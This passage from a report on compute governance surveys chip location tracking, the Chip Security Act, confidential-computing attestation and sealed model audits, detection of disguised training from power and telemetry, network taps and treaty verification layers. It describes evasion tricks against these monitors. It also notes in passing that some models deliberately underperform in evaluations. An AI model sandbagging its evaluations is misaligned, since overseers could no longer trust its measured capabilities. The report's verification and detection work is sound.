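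They would therefore let accredited private auditors do much of the inspecting, though no accreditation system exists yet. An auditor chosen and paid by the inspected company would have a reason not to look too closely, so BIS should probably assign auditors and repeat some of their inspections itself.

These methods should work well with cooperative operators and make smuggling harder. They are much weaker against a government, which can bar foreign inspectors from the building or instruct local staff to help with the deception.

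### The Chip Security Act

As introduced in May 2025, the Chip Security Act gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced AI chips before export. Licence holders would have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had gone to the wrong place or user or been tampered with. The Commerce and Defense Departments would also study additional security features for a year, and Commerce could then require suitable ones.

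The bill calls for techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day it becomes law, according to Avellar and Grunewald. It does not require location checks based on signal delays. The short deadline is more realistic because this wording does not oblige chip makers to invent anything. They might have a software check for existing chips ready in 180 days if they hurried, although Avellar and Grunewald allow about twice that long.

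The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 to 0 in March 2026. In early December, the journalist Maggie Eastland reported that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had given the last approval needed to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2027. Congress has passed that act every year for more than half a century, so the bill's chances are good. At that point, however, the bill was not yet law and the text of the package was not public. The White House often lobbies for changes at this stage. A year earlier, Nvidia led a campaign, with White House support, that removed another chip bill, the GAIN AI Act, from the defence package.

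The sources Eastland interviewed said that the bills in the package had changed little, but she describes the Chip Security Act as requiring "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism". If the final text includes that "or", Nvidia might be able to comply by using the inventory functions that Fleet Intelligence already has, including zones that operators fill in themselves. If the law required location verification, Nvidia would need evidence that does not depend on the operator's word. The Commerce Department might still settle this when it writes the detailed rules.

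The same package includes the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. It also contains provisions against Chinese companies using chips remotely, which could strengthen the uncertain legal basis of BIS's November rule.

### Cost, privacy and security

Nvidia and other companies in an industry group used to argue that chip tracking was untested and perhaps technically impossible. Nvidia can hardly call it impossible after its announcement of 30 November, but it is still fair to call it untested as long as nobody outside the company knows how often the location estimates are wrong.

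The direct costs are small, since Fleet Intelligence is free and Nvidia could easily pay for landmarks. Delays to ordinary business may cost more. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company that sells Nvidia hardware in Malaysia, told Martin that customers who had already passed background checks now faced more compliance requirements. He worried about "vilifying an entire region", but said his company would gladly adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped customers get approval. For companies like his, a tracking requirement may cost less than a licensing system that treats every buyer in Malaysia as a suspect.

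Privacy is a stronger objection to Fleet Intelligence than to location checks in general. The agent sends Nvidia detailed data on how busy a customer's chips are, which could reveal that the customer is growing or has started a large project. Some neoclouds may not want to share this with a supplier that has its own cloud business. Nvidia replies that the agent collects only machine data and that anyone can inspect its code. This helps, but customers cannot inspect what happens to the data in Nvidia's cloud service. A location check needs far less data, essentially the chip's identity, a signed reply and the time the reply took. A legal requirement could cover only these and leave the performance data optional.

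For the same reason, a regulator should not simply adopt Nvidia's settings. Operators can currently choose how long the service keeps their data, which is reasonable for a maintenance tool, but an audit of where chips were months earlier would need a retention period that operators could not shorten.

The security objection is that a tracking system creates new ways to attack a data centre. The agent only reads data, so its normal functions cannot change a chip's settings or switch it off, but any extra program on a server can have flaws. The central database would also be valuable to a hacker or a foreign intelligence service. It links chips to internet addresses and firmware versions, so anyone who stole it could look up which servers still run software with known weaknesses. BIS could reduce this danger too by storing only each chip's serial number, approved site and latest check result,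 and leaving the technical details with the operator.

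## Attestation: chips that report what software they run

Fleet Intelligence uses attestation to check once a day that a chip is genuine and has the right firmware. Attestation can also show which program a customer has loaded, if the program runs under confidential computing. The hardware then keeps the program and its data in a protected area, which the machine's operator can switch off but cannot read or alter. Cloud companies sell confidential computing to customers who do not want to trust them with sensitive data. A regulator could use it to check a developer's claims about a model without seeing the model.

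### From a key in the chip to a signed report

An AI chip cannot protect a program by itself, because the server's ordinary processor loads the program and passes data to the chip. That processor must protect the program and data too. Recent Intel and AMD processors can do this with a confidential virtual machine, a simulated computer whose memory the hardware encrypts. Nvidia's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains how an AI chip joins such a machine.

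Nvidia builds a key into each AI chip at the factory and issues a certificate for it. When the chip starts, it records a hash of the firmware it loads. A hash is a short number calculated from a file, and it changes if even one character of the file changes. The processor running the virtual machine records hashes of that machine's start-up software. On Intel processors, customers can also add hashes of their own programs, according to Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation*. The virtual machine and the AI chip then agree on a temporary key and encrypt everything they send each other.

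The AI chip and the processor each sign a report of their hashes, and a verifier checks both. Intel runs a service that checks the processor's report and forwards the AI chip's report to Nvidia, for up to eight chips per request. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing*, a set of technical notes, lists the checks on the AI chip. The verifier traces the chip's certificate back to Nvidia, confirms that Nvidia has not revoked it and compares the hashes with Nvidia's reference values. The chip runs the customer's programs only after these checks succeed. A customer can also hold back its data, or the key that decrypts its model's weights, until then.

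A matching hash identifies a program but does not show what the program does. To find out, somebody has to read the source code, build the program from it and confirm that the result has the same hash. This is practical for a short open-source evaluation program and much harder for Nvidia's part of the system. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) pieces together how the system works from scattered sources, because Nvidia publishes few specifications.

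### Which chips support it, and who uses it

Nvidia supports confidential computing on its Hopper and Blackwell chips, with up to eight chips in one protected machine. Ansari, relying on older work, reports that this support does not yet cover several chips at once. Blackwell chips encrypt the traffic between them, but eight-chip Hopper servers do not. Google's TPU v5p AI chip also has hardware-based security, according to dotmagazine's *Silicon-Level Sovereignty* (2026). But as Alpay and Alpay point out, many rented chips, especially consumer models, give the customer no attestation.

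Google Cloud rents out protected machines with H100s, and Alibaba Cloud sells a similar service. Someone who rents a whole machine can check what software it runs. A company can use one to analyse customer records without exposing them to the cloud provider, and a developer can run its model in somebody else's data centre with less risk that the operator will copy the weights. Ready-made AI services are further behind. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that neither Google's Vertex AI nor Amazon's Bedrock lets customers verify that a model is answering them from a protected area.

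### What it costs in speed

*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports tests on one H100 in Google's cloud. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports more varied tests on a server with eight B200s.

| Task | Chips | Cost of protection |
|---|---|---|
| Answering requests, 7-billion-parameter model | 1 H100 | 15% less output |
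| Answering requests, 30-billion-parameter model | 1 H100 | 17% less output |
| Answering requests, standard software | 1 B200 | 34–39% less output |
| Answering requests, adapted software | 1 B200 | Usually about 1% less output, 6.5% at worst |
| Answering requests, 229-billion-parameter model | 8 B200s | About 3% less output, 14% when answers are short |
| Training with 16-bit numbers | 8 B200s | 11–13% more time |
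| Training with 8-bit numbers | 8 B200s | 24% more time |

Wang and colleagues report losses of 17.7 and 21.1 per cent for the H100 because they divide the lost output by the protected speed instead of the normal speed. They also found that users waited 22 to 28 per cent longer for the first word of an answer.

Protection hardly slows the chip's arithmetic. The delay comes from encrypted communication, and Asad and Grunseid traced much of it to the instructions that the processor sends to the AI chip. Each took 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.45. One widely used program sends about 185 instructions for every step of generating text, which adds

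185 × 12.25 microseconds ≈ 2.3 milliseconds

to a step that normally takes 4.5. Software that sends the instructions in one bundle avoids most of this delay. No software can remove the cost of encrypting traffic between AI chips, and training suffers most because the chips constantly exchange results.

A slowdown of 11 to 13 per cent would stretch a 100-day training run to 111 to 113 days. Developers could accept that if their competitors faced the same delay. But Asad and Grunseid tested training only on eight chips in one server, and a frontier run needs thousands of servers. Protected mode currently stops network equipment from reading an AI chip's memory directly, so data for another server has to go through the processor. In one test, data moved from the processor to a protected chip at 3.5 gigabytes per second, compared with 51.6 without protection. A bottleneck like this would probably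 make training across servers impractical at frontier scale. A new standard would bring the network equipment into the protected area too, once all the parts support it.

Both groups measured speed but not security. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field, so an independent group should check their lowest figures.

### What a report proves and what a regulator needs

| Claim | Can attestation support it today? |
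|---|---|
| This is a genuine chip with approved firmware | Yes, if its key is still secret |
| A particular program started on this machine | Yes, if the hashes cover the program |
| The chip is in Malaysia | Only together with a timed reply |
| The model got a certain score in an evaluation | Yes, if the evaluation ran in the protected area |
| A training run stayed below 10^25 FLOP | Not for a run across many servers |
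| The developer left no chips out | No |

For a small training run, a regulator could approve a program that counts parameters and tokens, calculates the FLOP and includes the total in a signed report. A cluster of 100,000 chips would need 12,500 protected machines, each with its own report. The regulator would have to establish that the machines all worked on the same run, and that each stage began with the weights the previous stage produced. Otherwise the developer could present one large run as several small ones. O'Gara and colleagues list attestation across many machines as an open research question. They see a similar difficulty with training data, because in some large clusters only some of the chips handle it, and reports from the others contain no evidence about what the model learned from.

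The H100 has internal counters that record how many operations it performs, which seems to be the measurement a regulator would want, but Nvidia turns its performance counters off in full protected mode because their readings could reveal something about the customer's work. A regulator therefore cannot yet get this measurement from a chip running with full confidentiality.

Attestation is weakest at exposing what a developer omits. A company that owns 12,000 chips could show a regulator valid reports from 10,000 and train a secret model on the rest. An operator could also restart a chip in ordinary mode, use it for something else and then return it to protected mode, and the reports from before and after would not cover the time in between. The regulator needs a registry or an inspection to notice the missing chips, and reports without gaps to notice the missing hours.

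### Audits in a sealed machine

Attestation suits evaluations better, because they are much smaller than training runs and are meant to prove a positive claim. It can also protect both parties' secrets. A developer does not want to give an auditor its weights, and the auditor does not want to share the test questions, since the developer could train the model on them. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which both send their secrets to a protected machine that neither can look into.

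The machine starts from software that anyone can inspect, creates a fresh encryption key and attests to both. The developer and the auditor each check this evidence, then the developer encrypts the model and the auditor encrypts the test for that key. The machine decrypts them, runs the test in isolation and releases a single overall score. It signs the score with hashes of the model, the test program and the questions, and publishes the signed record in a public log. If the developer later serves the model from a protected machine too, each answer can come with a signed record linking it to the audited model and its score.

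The prototype ran on AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's protected machines, which use only ordinary processors. Schnabl and colleagues therefore used a compressed version of a small model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three tests, which covered general knowledge, summarising and toxic output.

| | Protected machine, compressed model | Ordinary AI chip, full-precision model |
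|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers on general knowledge | 51.4% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.6% |

An audit of 100,000 tokens would take about 15 hours on the protected machine, compared with eight minutes on the AI chip, and would cost about 48 times as much. The paper's figure of 21.7 times matches the comparison between an unprotected ordinary processor and an AI chip. Most of the extra cost comes from using an ordinary processor instead of an AI chip, and protecting that processor roughly doubles the cost. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version on protected AI chips to cost perhaps five times as much as an ordinary evaluation. The later B200 measurements suggest it could cost far less than that.

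*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) considers protected areas viable for governing smaller models, but not yet for frontier systems. The size limit is now higher for evaluations. Asad and Grunseid ran a 397-billion-parameter model on eight protected B200s, so an auditor could probably test a model of that size on a single server.

Signing a score does not make the underlying test more reliable. Some models deliberately underperform in evaluations, and a sealed machine would certify the low score. Certifying that one model is a compressed copy of another also does not show that the two behave alike. In the prototype, the compressed model did worse on general knowledge than the full one, partly because of other differences in the set-up. Any further training changes the weights and their hash, so each new version needs its own audit. Evaluations in which the model browses the internet or human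 experts judge its answers would be harder to seal off.

Other researchers are attesting different steps. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) aims to prove that an AI agent's guardrail, a check on its behaviour, ran. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) applies attestation to AI systems that assess grant applications, and cautions that the evidence depends on up-to-date reference values and on trust in the hardware maker.

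### When the operator is the suspect

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat the protections of current Intel and AMD processors. SecurityWeek reports that the researchers also broke Nvidia's attestation for AI chips, which relies on those processors.

AMD (2025) replied that it plans no fix, because its system was never supposed to withstand physical attacks. Intel (2025) likewise said that such attacks remain outside the scope of its protections. In a white paper published two months before the findings, Nvidia promises protection against "basic physical attacks" but excludes "sophisticated" ones.

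This position is defensible for ordinary cloud use, where the main dangers are hackers, other customers and curious administrators, who mostly work through software. The cloud company guards its building and would lose customers if its staff tampered with servers. In compute governance, the company that guards the building may be the one under investigation. It can take as long as it needs to dismantle a server, and nobody will report the intrusion. An operator who wants to deceive a regulator can also choose any of its own machines and prepare it in advance, whereas a data thief has to reach the particular machine that holds the data.

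Nvidia can revoke a chip's certificate, but only after it learns that somebody has compromised the chip. Seals, cameras and surprise inspections would make tampering riskier. For audits, a simpler remedy is to run them in the data centre of a third company that both sides trust not to tamper with its machines. The operator can then be trusted, as ordinary cloud security assumes. This will not work for a large training run, because no developer will move 100,000 chips there.

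Governments would also have to trust the manufacturer. Nvidia issues the certificates and publishes the reference values, so in principle it could certify a fake chip. A Chinese inspector has little reason to rely on an American company for this, and an American inspector would have the same doubts about a Chinese one. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on several makers' hardware, so each party can choose which result to believe. But a flaw in any one of these systems could expose the model and the test questions.

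### Ratings for three uses

Confidential computing is commercially deployed to protect data and model weights, and the technology is mature on single servers. It counts as a pilot on the readiness scale because customers choose to use it and no AI law requires it.

Attestable audits are a prototype. They could soon be usable with cooperative developers. If a neutral company hosts the machine, they could also soon be usable with companies that try to evade them. Ansari similarly rates attestation built on existing commercial systems as near-term, but says a version that can resist governments requires research and development.

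Trustworthy attestation is an open research problem when a state owns the hardware, because attestation depends on the same keys as location checks. Enclosures that erase the key when opened might help, but nobody has shown that they would work against a state.

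## Observing a data centre from outside its chips

An inspector who cannot trust a chip's own reports can still measure the electricity going into a building and the data crossing its boundary. Chips cannot run without power, and their results are of little use until someone gets them out of the building. These measurements do not depend on a secret key inside the chip, but they give a much rougher picture than attestation, and operators can try to disguise their work.

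### What bills and electricity totals show

Besides chip-hours, cloud companies record how a customer's chips are connected. *Governing Through the Cloud* treats this as a useful clue, because a customer who wants many chips on one fast network is much more likely than others to be planning large-scale training. Cloud companies write these records themselves, so the records help them monitor customers but are weak evidence when the company itself is under suspicion.

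Electricity consumption puts an upper limit on computation. At about 1.25 kilowatts for each H100 and its share of the server, a site that draws 10 megawatts before cooling can run 8,000 chips. At 40 per cent utilisation they perform about 3.2 × 10^18 operations per second, and would need

10^25 ÷ (3.2 × 10^18) ≈ 3.1 × 10^6 seconds,

or 36 days, to reach the European threshold. The inspector learns that the site could have trained such a model, but not that it did. As Ansari points out, climate simulations and financial modelling can draw just as much power. The inspector also has to know which chips are inside, since newer ones do more work per watt.

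### The 95 per cent result

Workload classification is meant to close this gap by inferring from outside signals whether a computer is training a model or doing something else. One early result comes from the MIT Supercloud Dataset, a collection of records from a research computing cluster. A program trained on the records of past jobs classified others using the cluster's power draw and network traffic and how busy each server's chips and memory were. Ansari reports that such programs identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model.

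This result provides little evidence about operators who disguise their work. The researchers using an academic cluster had no reason to hide anything, so the program learned what ordinary training looks like. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists ways to defeat such a program, including adding noise to a job's chip use and splitting the job across several accounts or providers. *Governing Through the Cloud* adds that such results may not carry over to frontier AI in commercial data centres.

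Even if nobody disguises their jobs, 95 per cent accuracy produces many false alarms when large training runs are rare. Suppose a cloud company handles 10,000 jobs in a month, 100 of which are large training runs, and the program classifies 95 per cent of the training runs and 95 per cent of the other jobs correctly. It finds 95 of the training runs and wrongly flags 495 of the other 9,900 jobs, so only 95 of its 590 alarms, or 16 per cent, are correct. If only ten of the 10,000 jobs were large training runs, about 2 per cent of the alarms would be correct. A program that never raised an alarm would find no training runs but would still be 99 per cent accurate in the first case.

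Billing records can remove much of this problem. If they show that only 500 of the 10,000 jobs are big enough to matter, including all 100 training runs, the program could wrongly flag only the other 400. It would flag 20 of those, and 83 per cent of its alarms would be correct.

### Tests with disguised training

In April 2026 Ansari wrote that nobody had systematically tested workload classification against deliberate evasion. Three papers have since done so, using signals measured progressively farther from the chip: Rahman and Tajdari (2026), *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*; Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*; and Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*.

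| Test | Signal | Tested on | Main result | Hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine readings from the chip, once a second | Nine chip models, up to eight chips at a time | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% detected |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current in one chip's power cables, 10 million readings a second | One H200 | 97% accuracy | 48–88% detected, or 98–100% with an extra rule |
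| Kimpson and colleagues | Power draw of a whole data centre, at least 2 readings a second | Simulation only | At least 96% of training detected | 27% of five-minute periods detected, but 87% of runs within a day |

Rahman and Tajdari built a program to detect AI training from readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power draw, temperature and memory use. Over five rounds, they invented ways to disguise training and then retrained the program to recognise them. Some disguises added idle time or imitated cryptocurrency mining. In the last round, they designed disguises using full knowledge of how the program worked. One split four seconds of training across two consecutive five-second measuring periods, so that it filled less than half of each. Another ran a copy of the program and trained only while the copy's estimated probability of training was below 30 per cent.

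These tricks escaped detection up to 94 per cent of the time. After retraining, the program caught every disguise it had seen before, but only 43 to 87 per cent of cases where the trick was new to it. Whichever side adapts last therefore has the advantage, and a regulator can retrain its program only after learning about a new trick in some other way. The program caught at least 99.6 per cent of disguises spread over several chips, which is encouraging because frontier training always uses many chips.

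False alarms would remain a problem. The program wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of the cases that were not training. In the test, 97 per cent of its alarms were correct, mainly because more than half of the recorded runs were training. If only 100 of 10,000 jobs were training runs, about a quarter of its alarms would be correct.

The readings also come from the chip, through software that the data centre's operator controls. A cloud company can use them to watch its customers, who control only their own programs. A regulator watching the operator would first need hardware that prevents the operator from forging the readings.

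### A clamp on the power cable

Gargiulo and Kulp measured an H200's power draw with a current sensor clamped around its power cables instead of using the chip's own readings. They recorded 930 five-second samples, covering 17 language models and 25 activities unrelated to AI. Training was distinguishable mostly by the optimiser update, when the chip changes the model's weights at the end of each step. Memory speed limits this operation, so the arithmetic circuits have less to do and power draw briefly dips.

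Gargiulo and Kulp then tried four disguises, including spreading out the update and mixing training with decoy inference. The detector caught three of them at least 99 per cent of the time without having seen that disguise before. The fourth used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of weights instead of the whole model, and hid short updates among long stretches of inference. Adding a rule that looked for the dip raised detection to 98–100 per cent, but they added it to deal with this disguise, so the result is weaker evidence that the detector would catch a new one. LoRA also restricts what the model can learn, which makes it a poor way to train a frontier model from scratch.

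The disguises reduced training speed by between 28 and 69 per cent. A 100-day run would take 139 to 326 days, a delay that would matter to a developer in a race. But every training sample contained at least one complete update. If a real run updated its weights less often than every five seconds, some samples would miss the dip, and the inspector would have to record for longer. A cluster of 100,000 chips would also need 100,000 clamps, and probably inspectors on site to protect them.

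### One meter for the whole building

Kimpson and colleagues considered a single meter on a data centre's main supply. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate at the same time, then wait while they exchange results. In their model, these exchanges happen roughly once a second and the chips' power draw falls by about 30 per cent during each one, so the whole building's consumption pulses. Inference does not produce this pulse because the servers handle different requests at different moments.

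The pulse is hard to follow because its rate drifts when a chip overheats or a network link slows down. Kimpson and colleagues adapted a method from sonar that finds the most plausible slowly changing rhythm in a noisy signal. The method needs at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, it found only 33 per cent of training, so an ordinary electricity meter that adds up consumption over many minutes would not work.

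Of eight ways to hide the pulse, only greatly varying how much work the chips do in each step worked well. The strongest version hid training in 73 per cent of five-minute periods without slowing the chips. But in an experiment, a small language model trained this way needed 93 per cent more computation to reach the same result. Nobody knows whether the increase would be as large for a frontier model.

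The detector allows false alarms in 1 per cent of five-minute periods, or about three a day at an innocent data centre. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the evidence from many periods and raised an alarm only when the total became very unlikely for an innocent site. This reduced false alarms to about one site in 1,000 and still caught 87 per cent of the best-disguised runs within a day. Most of the others would probably have gone undetected however long the inspector watched.

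All these figures come from simulated data centres. Kimpson and colleagues based the training part of their simulation on published measurements, but they had to construct the inference part themselves and did not check it against real recordings. Some harmless work, such as processing a large batch of stored requests, may also have a regular rhythm. The meter also cannot distinguish a permitted training run from a forbidden one.

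Batteries are a more serious difficulty because an operator could discharge them while the chips calculate and recharge them during each exchange, which would flatten the building's demand without slowing the training. Data centres may install batteries for this purpose anyway to protect the grid. An inspector could put a meter between the batteries and the chips, or on the batteries themselves, which would charge and discharge in the same rhythm as the training. If the batteries were inside the server racks, the meters would have to go there too.

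Workload classification is at the prototype stage for cloud companies monitoring their customers. The building meter is a design that could soon be tested at a real site. Recognising training that a state deliberately disguises remains an open research problem, because every test so far covers a limited list of disguises and a state can invent others.

### Traffic between groups of chips

Network traffic offers another way to distinguish training from inference. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes that communication between chips could reveal much about the overall computation. It adds that power readings could serve as a cross-check because they are hard to falsify without physical changes.

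Large-scale training needs fast connections because the chips must repeatedly combine their results. Suppose two groups of chips each train a copy of a model with 400 billion parameters on different data. After each step, they must combine the adjustments they have calculated, one number for every parameter. At two bytes per number, each group has 800 gigabytes to share per step, or 80 gigabytes per second if a step takes ten seconds.

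Inference sends out far less data than training. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) estimates that chatbots often send each token in about 200 bytes of packaging. A group of chips generating 100,000 tokens per second would therefore send out about 20 megabytes per second, 4,000 times less than in the training example.

Scher and Thiergart suggest using this difference to limit what chips can do. A group of 128 chips, for example, would have fast internal connections but a link to the outside that is fast enough to send answers to users and too slow for the exchanges that training requires. They think minor changes to existing equipment would be enough. Inspectors would need access to the building to check for extra cables, but not to the operator's code. Developers can partly get around such a limit by compressing model adjustments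 or combining them less often.

A network tap can instead record the traffic, so that inspectors can compare it with what the operator says the chips were doing. Recording everything is impractical because the link in the example would fill about 6.9 petabytes (6.9 million gigabytes) of storage a day. Baker and colleagues therefore propose recording a random sample, which a trusted computer could check by repeating parts of the declared work. Capturing all communication between chips would require manufacturers to redesign some of the most advanced parts of a server. Taps farther from the chips are easier to install but miss the traffic within each group of chips. If the traffic is encrypted, the operator also has to share the key.

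### A tap at the edge of the data centre

Cankaya and colleagues propose placing a network tap where the data centre connects to the outside world. The device would calculate a hash of everything that enters or leaves and send only the hashes to the inspector, while the operator would keep the data. Later, the inspector could pick hashes at random and require the operator to submit the matching data to a secure facility, which would check whether it came from the declared work. If the operator had misreported 0.1 per cent of its records, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 per cent chance of catching at least one.

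The operator would have to store a lot of data. Cankaya and colleagues describe 100 gigabits per second as a typical speed for one link at the edge of a data centre. At full capacity, such a link carries about 1.1 petabytes a day. If a treaty required operators to keep a year's records, they would need almost 400 petabytes of storage for each link running at full capacity, although real traffic would usually be lower.

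An operator could also hide messages in the timing of data packets or in their header fields. To prevent this, the device would resend packets at its own pace and overwrite those fields with random numbers that neither side could choose alone. Passive optical splitters, which copy the light in a fibre without software, would let the operator check that the inspector receives only hashes. This arrangement does not need a processor that both sides trust.

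The device exists only as a design. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration model to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, plus relatively cheap parts. The device would make it harder to get the results of secret computing out of the data centre, but it would not stop the computing itself. It would work best when the results are large. Sending an 800-gigabyte model through a hidden channel at one megabit per second would take 74 days. But someone could leave a secret model inside the data centre and use it to solve a problem whose answer fits on one page. Somebody would also have to guard the building, since an employee could carry the data out on a disk.

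### Looking for undeclared sites

Meters and taps work only at sites that inspectors know about. Satellite and aerial photographs can show new buildings, power lines and cooling equipment, and infrared images can show waste heat. These images reveal where a large facility may be and roughly how much power it uses, but not whether it contains AI chips.

Large sites are much easier to find than small ones. A cluster of 100,000 H100s draws about 125 megawatts before cooling, while 5,000 chips draw about 6 megawatts, which would hardly stand out beside a factory. Ansari gives the example of BLOOM, an open language model whose training used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, a steady load of only 150 kilowatts. Underground or underwater sites would be even harder to spot.

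Baker and colleagues therefore treat satellite images as a supplement, along with news reports, social media posts and records from companies that supply data-centre equipment. Each of these sources can suggest where to send inspectors. Hiding a site also creates new risks for the operator. For example, few companies know how to build a data centre underwater, and any of their employees might report the project.

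### Six layers for an agreement between states

Political interest in such checks is growing. In July 2026, employees of AI companies wrote a letter asking for tools to pace AI development, and in September the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI. If the two governments agreed on limits, each would want to check that the other was complying.

According to Baker and colleagues, an inspector has to establish four things: that a state has described its declared computing accurately, that this computing follows the rules, that its known data centres do no undeclared work, and that it has no hidden ones. A system of checks is only as strong as its weakest check, because a state that wants to cheat will do so where it is least likely to get caught. Baker and colleagues' proposals cover only activities that use thousands of AI chips for several months.

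They describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four parts.

| Layer | What it requires | Could it start with existing equipment? |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips that reliably record their work even when their owner attacks them | Not against a state |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have examined, software to analyse the traffic and a trusted computer cluster | No |
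| Power meters and other physical sensors | Protected sensors, accurate predictions of how much power declared work should use and a trusted cluster | Only for measurements and trials |
| Whistleblower programmes | Safe contact with inspectors, protection and perhaps rewards | Yes |
| Staff interviews | Regular access to employees and agreed limits on questions | Yes |
| National intelligence | Spies, intercepted communications and cyber operations | Yes, and states already use it |

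Replacing chips whose security features a state could defeat would be expensive. Baker and colleagues calculate that 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Taps and sensors can be added to many existing chips, and their designers can focus on security instead of speed. However, precise checks might require a sensor for every chip, which would mean millions of sensors.

The layers are not fully independent, because network taps and physical sensors both depend on a trusted cluster to analyse their data. If two governments could not agree on how to build and guard that cluster, they would lose much of both layers. Neither taps nor sensors can find a hidden data centre, so to deal with one, these layers would rely on tracking chips from the factory onward or on servers that block forbidden work.

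To help whistleblowers, Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees see some of what their employer has told inspectors, so that they can recognise a lie. Regular in-person meetings would make it harder for a government to silence them. There are many potential witnesses. Published contributor lists include 287 people for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini, and leave out most of the people who build and maintain data centres. The number of potential witnesses could fall as AI systems take over more of the research, and a government could restrict a secret project to a small, vetted group.

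Governments could begin with interviews, whistleblower programmes and chip counts while engineers test meters and taps at a few sites. Interviews and whistleblower programmes can also make the technical checks harder to defeat, because a government that wants to falsify a power meter or replace a chip needs people to do it, and each person involved might reveal it.

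## Proving what a training run or a deployed model computed

Evidence from witnesses and meters can contradict a developer's account, but a verifier also needs a way to confirm a true one. Suppose a developer declares that a cluster spent March training a certain model on certain data. The verifier, perhaps a regulator or a treaty inspectorate, has to establish that this computation took place and that the cluster did nothing else that month. The developer will cooperate only if its weights and data stay secret. Attestation could show that the computation took place if the verifier trusted the chips. The methods below rely instead on the results of the computation, which are hard to produce in any other way.

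### Fingerprints of the weights

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes a scheme for checking training runs. It begins on the chip, whose memory holds part of the model's weights during training. At random moments the firmware pauses the chip, copies those weights to the developer's storage and calculates their hash, which it keeps on the chip or sends to a server that the verifier trusts. The moments have to be random because a developer who knew the schedule could swap in other weights just before each copy.

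The developer also keeps a training record containing the settings, the random seed, the data in the order it was used, and checkpoints, which are full copies of the weights saved at intervals. When an inspector finds a hash on a chip, the developer must produce the record of the run it came from. The weights can identify the run because even one chip's share consists of millions of numbers, which should be very hard to reproduce with different data or settings.

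An inspector needs to read only some of the chips. If each chip saves a hash every ten days on average, as Shavit assumes, 771 chip inspections a year would give a 90 per cent chance of catching a run of about 10^25 FLOP by an owner of 100,000 H100s, even if the run used only 314 of the chips for a whole year. Smaller runs leave fewer traces, so the same chance of catching one the size of GPT-3 (about 3 × 10^23 FLOP) would require 24,300 inspections a year. For a world with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, Shavit estimates that finding every run of 10^25 FLOP would take about 232,000 inspections a year. That would require 232 inspectors checking 1,000 chips each, compared with the 280 active inspectors the IAEA had in 2021.

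### Recomputing a sample

The record could still be false. Repeating the whole run to check it would take as much compute as the original, so the verifier recomputes only a sample. It picks a checkpoint at random, trains from there to the next checkpoint on the declared data, and compares the result with the recorded one. The developer must hand over hashes of the entire record before the verifier chooses. Otherwise, the developer could prepare only the segments it knew the verifier would test.

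As with random tests of chips in a data centre, the number of checks a verifier needs depends on the share of false segments and barely on the length of the run. If 1 per cent are false, 300 checks have a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.99^300) of finding at least one. But 1 per cent of a 100-day run is a day of training. If the developer falsified only 0.1 per cent, 300 checks would have a 26 per cent chance of finding a false segment, and the verifier would need about 3,000 to reach 95 per cent.

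Shorter segments reduce the compute needed for each check but require more checkpoints. Suppose the run took 10^25 FLOP and the model has 405 billion parameters, so each checkpoint takes up about 810 gigabytes.

| Segments | Work in 300 checks | Time on 1,000 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation | Storage for the checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3% of the run | 9 days | 8 petabytes |
| 100,000 | 0.3% of the run | 21 hours | 81 petabytes |

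The storage figures cover the weights alone. The verifier also needs the optimiser's internal state, which can take up more space than the weights.

Shavit proposes protecting the developer's secrets by doing the recomputation on a "trusted cluster" that both sides have examined and that has no connection to the outside world. The developer loads the record there, and the verifier learns only whether the hashes match and the segments pass verification. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a design from MIRI, also relies on random samples and isolated recomputation, but it takes its records from network taps instead of the chips' firmware, so the verifier does not have to trust firmware on a machine that the developer controls.

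### Why two honest runs differ

Rerunning a computation usually doesn't reproduce its output exactly. Computers round their results, so the order of additions can change the total. With three significant figures, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, since each 1,004 rounds down, but 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010. AI chips divide long sums among many circuits, and the order can change with the chip model, the software and the number of requests the machine is handling. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters received the same prompt 1,000 times, with random choice switched off, and gave 80 different answers.

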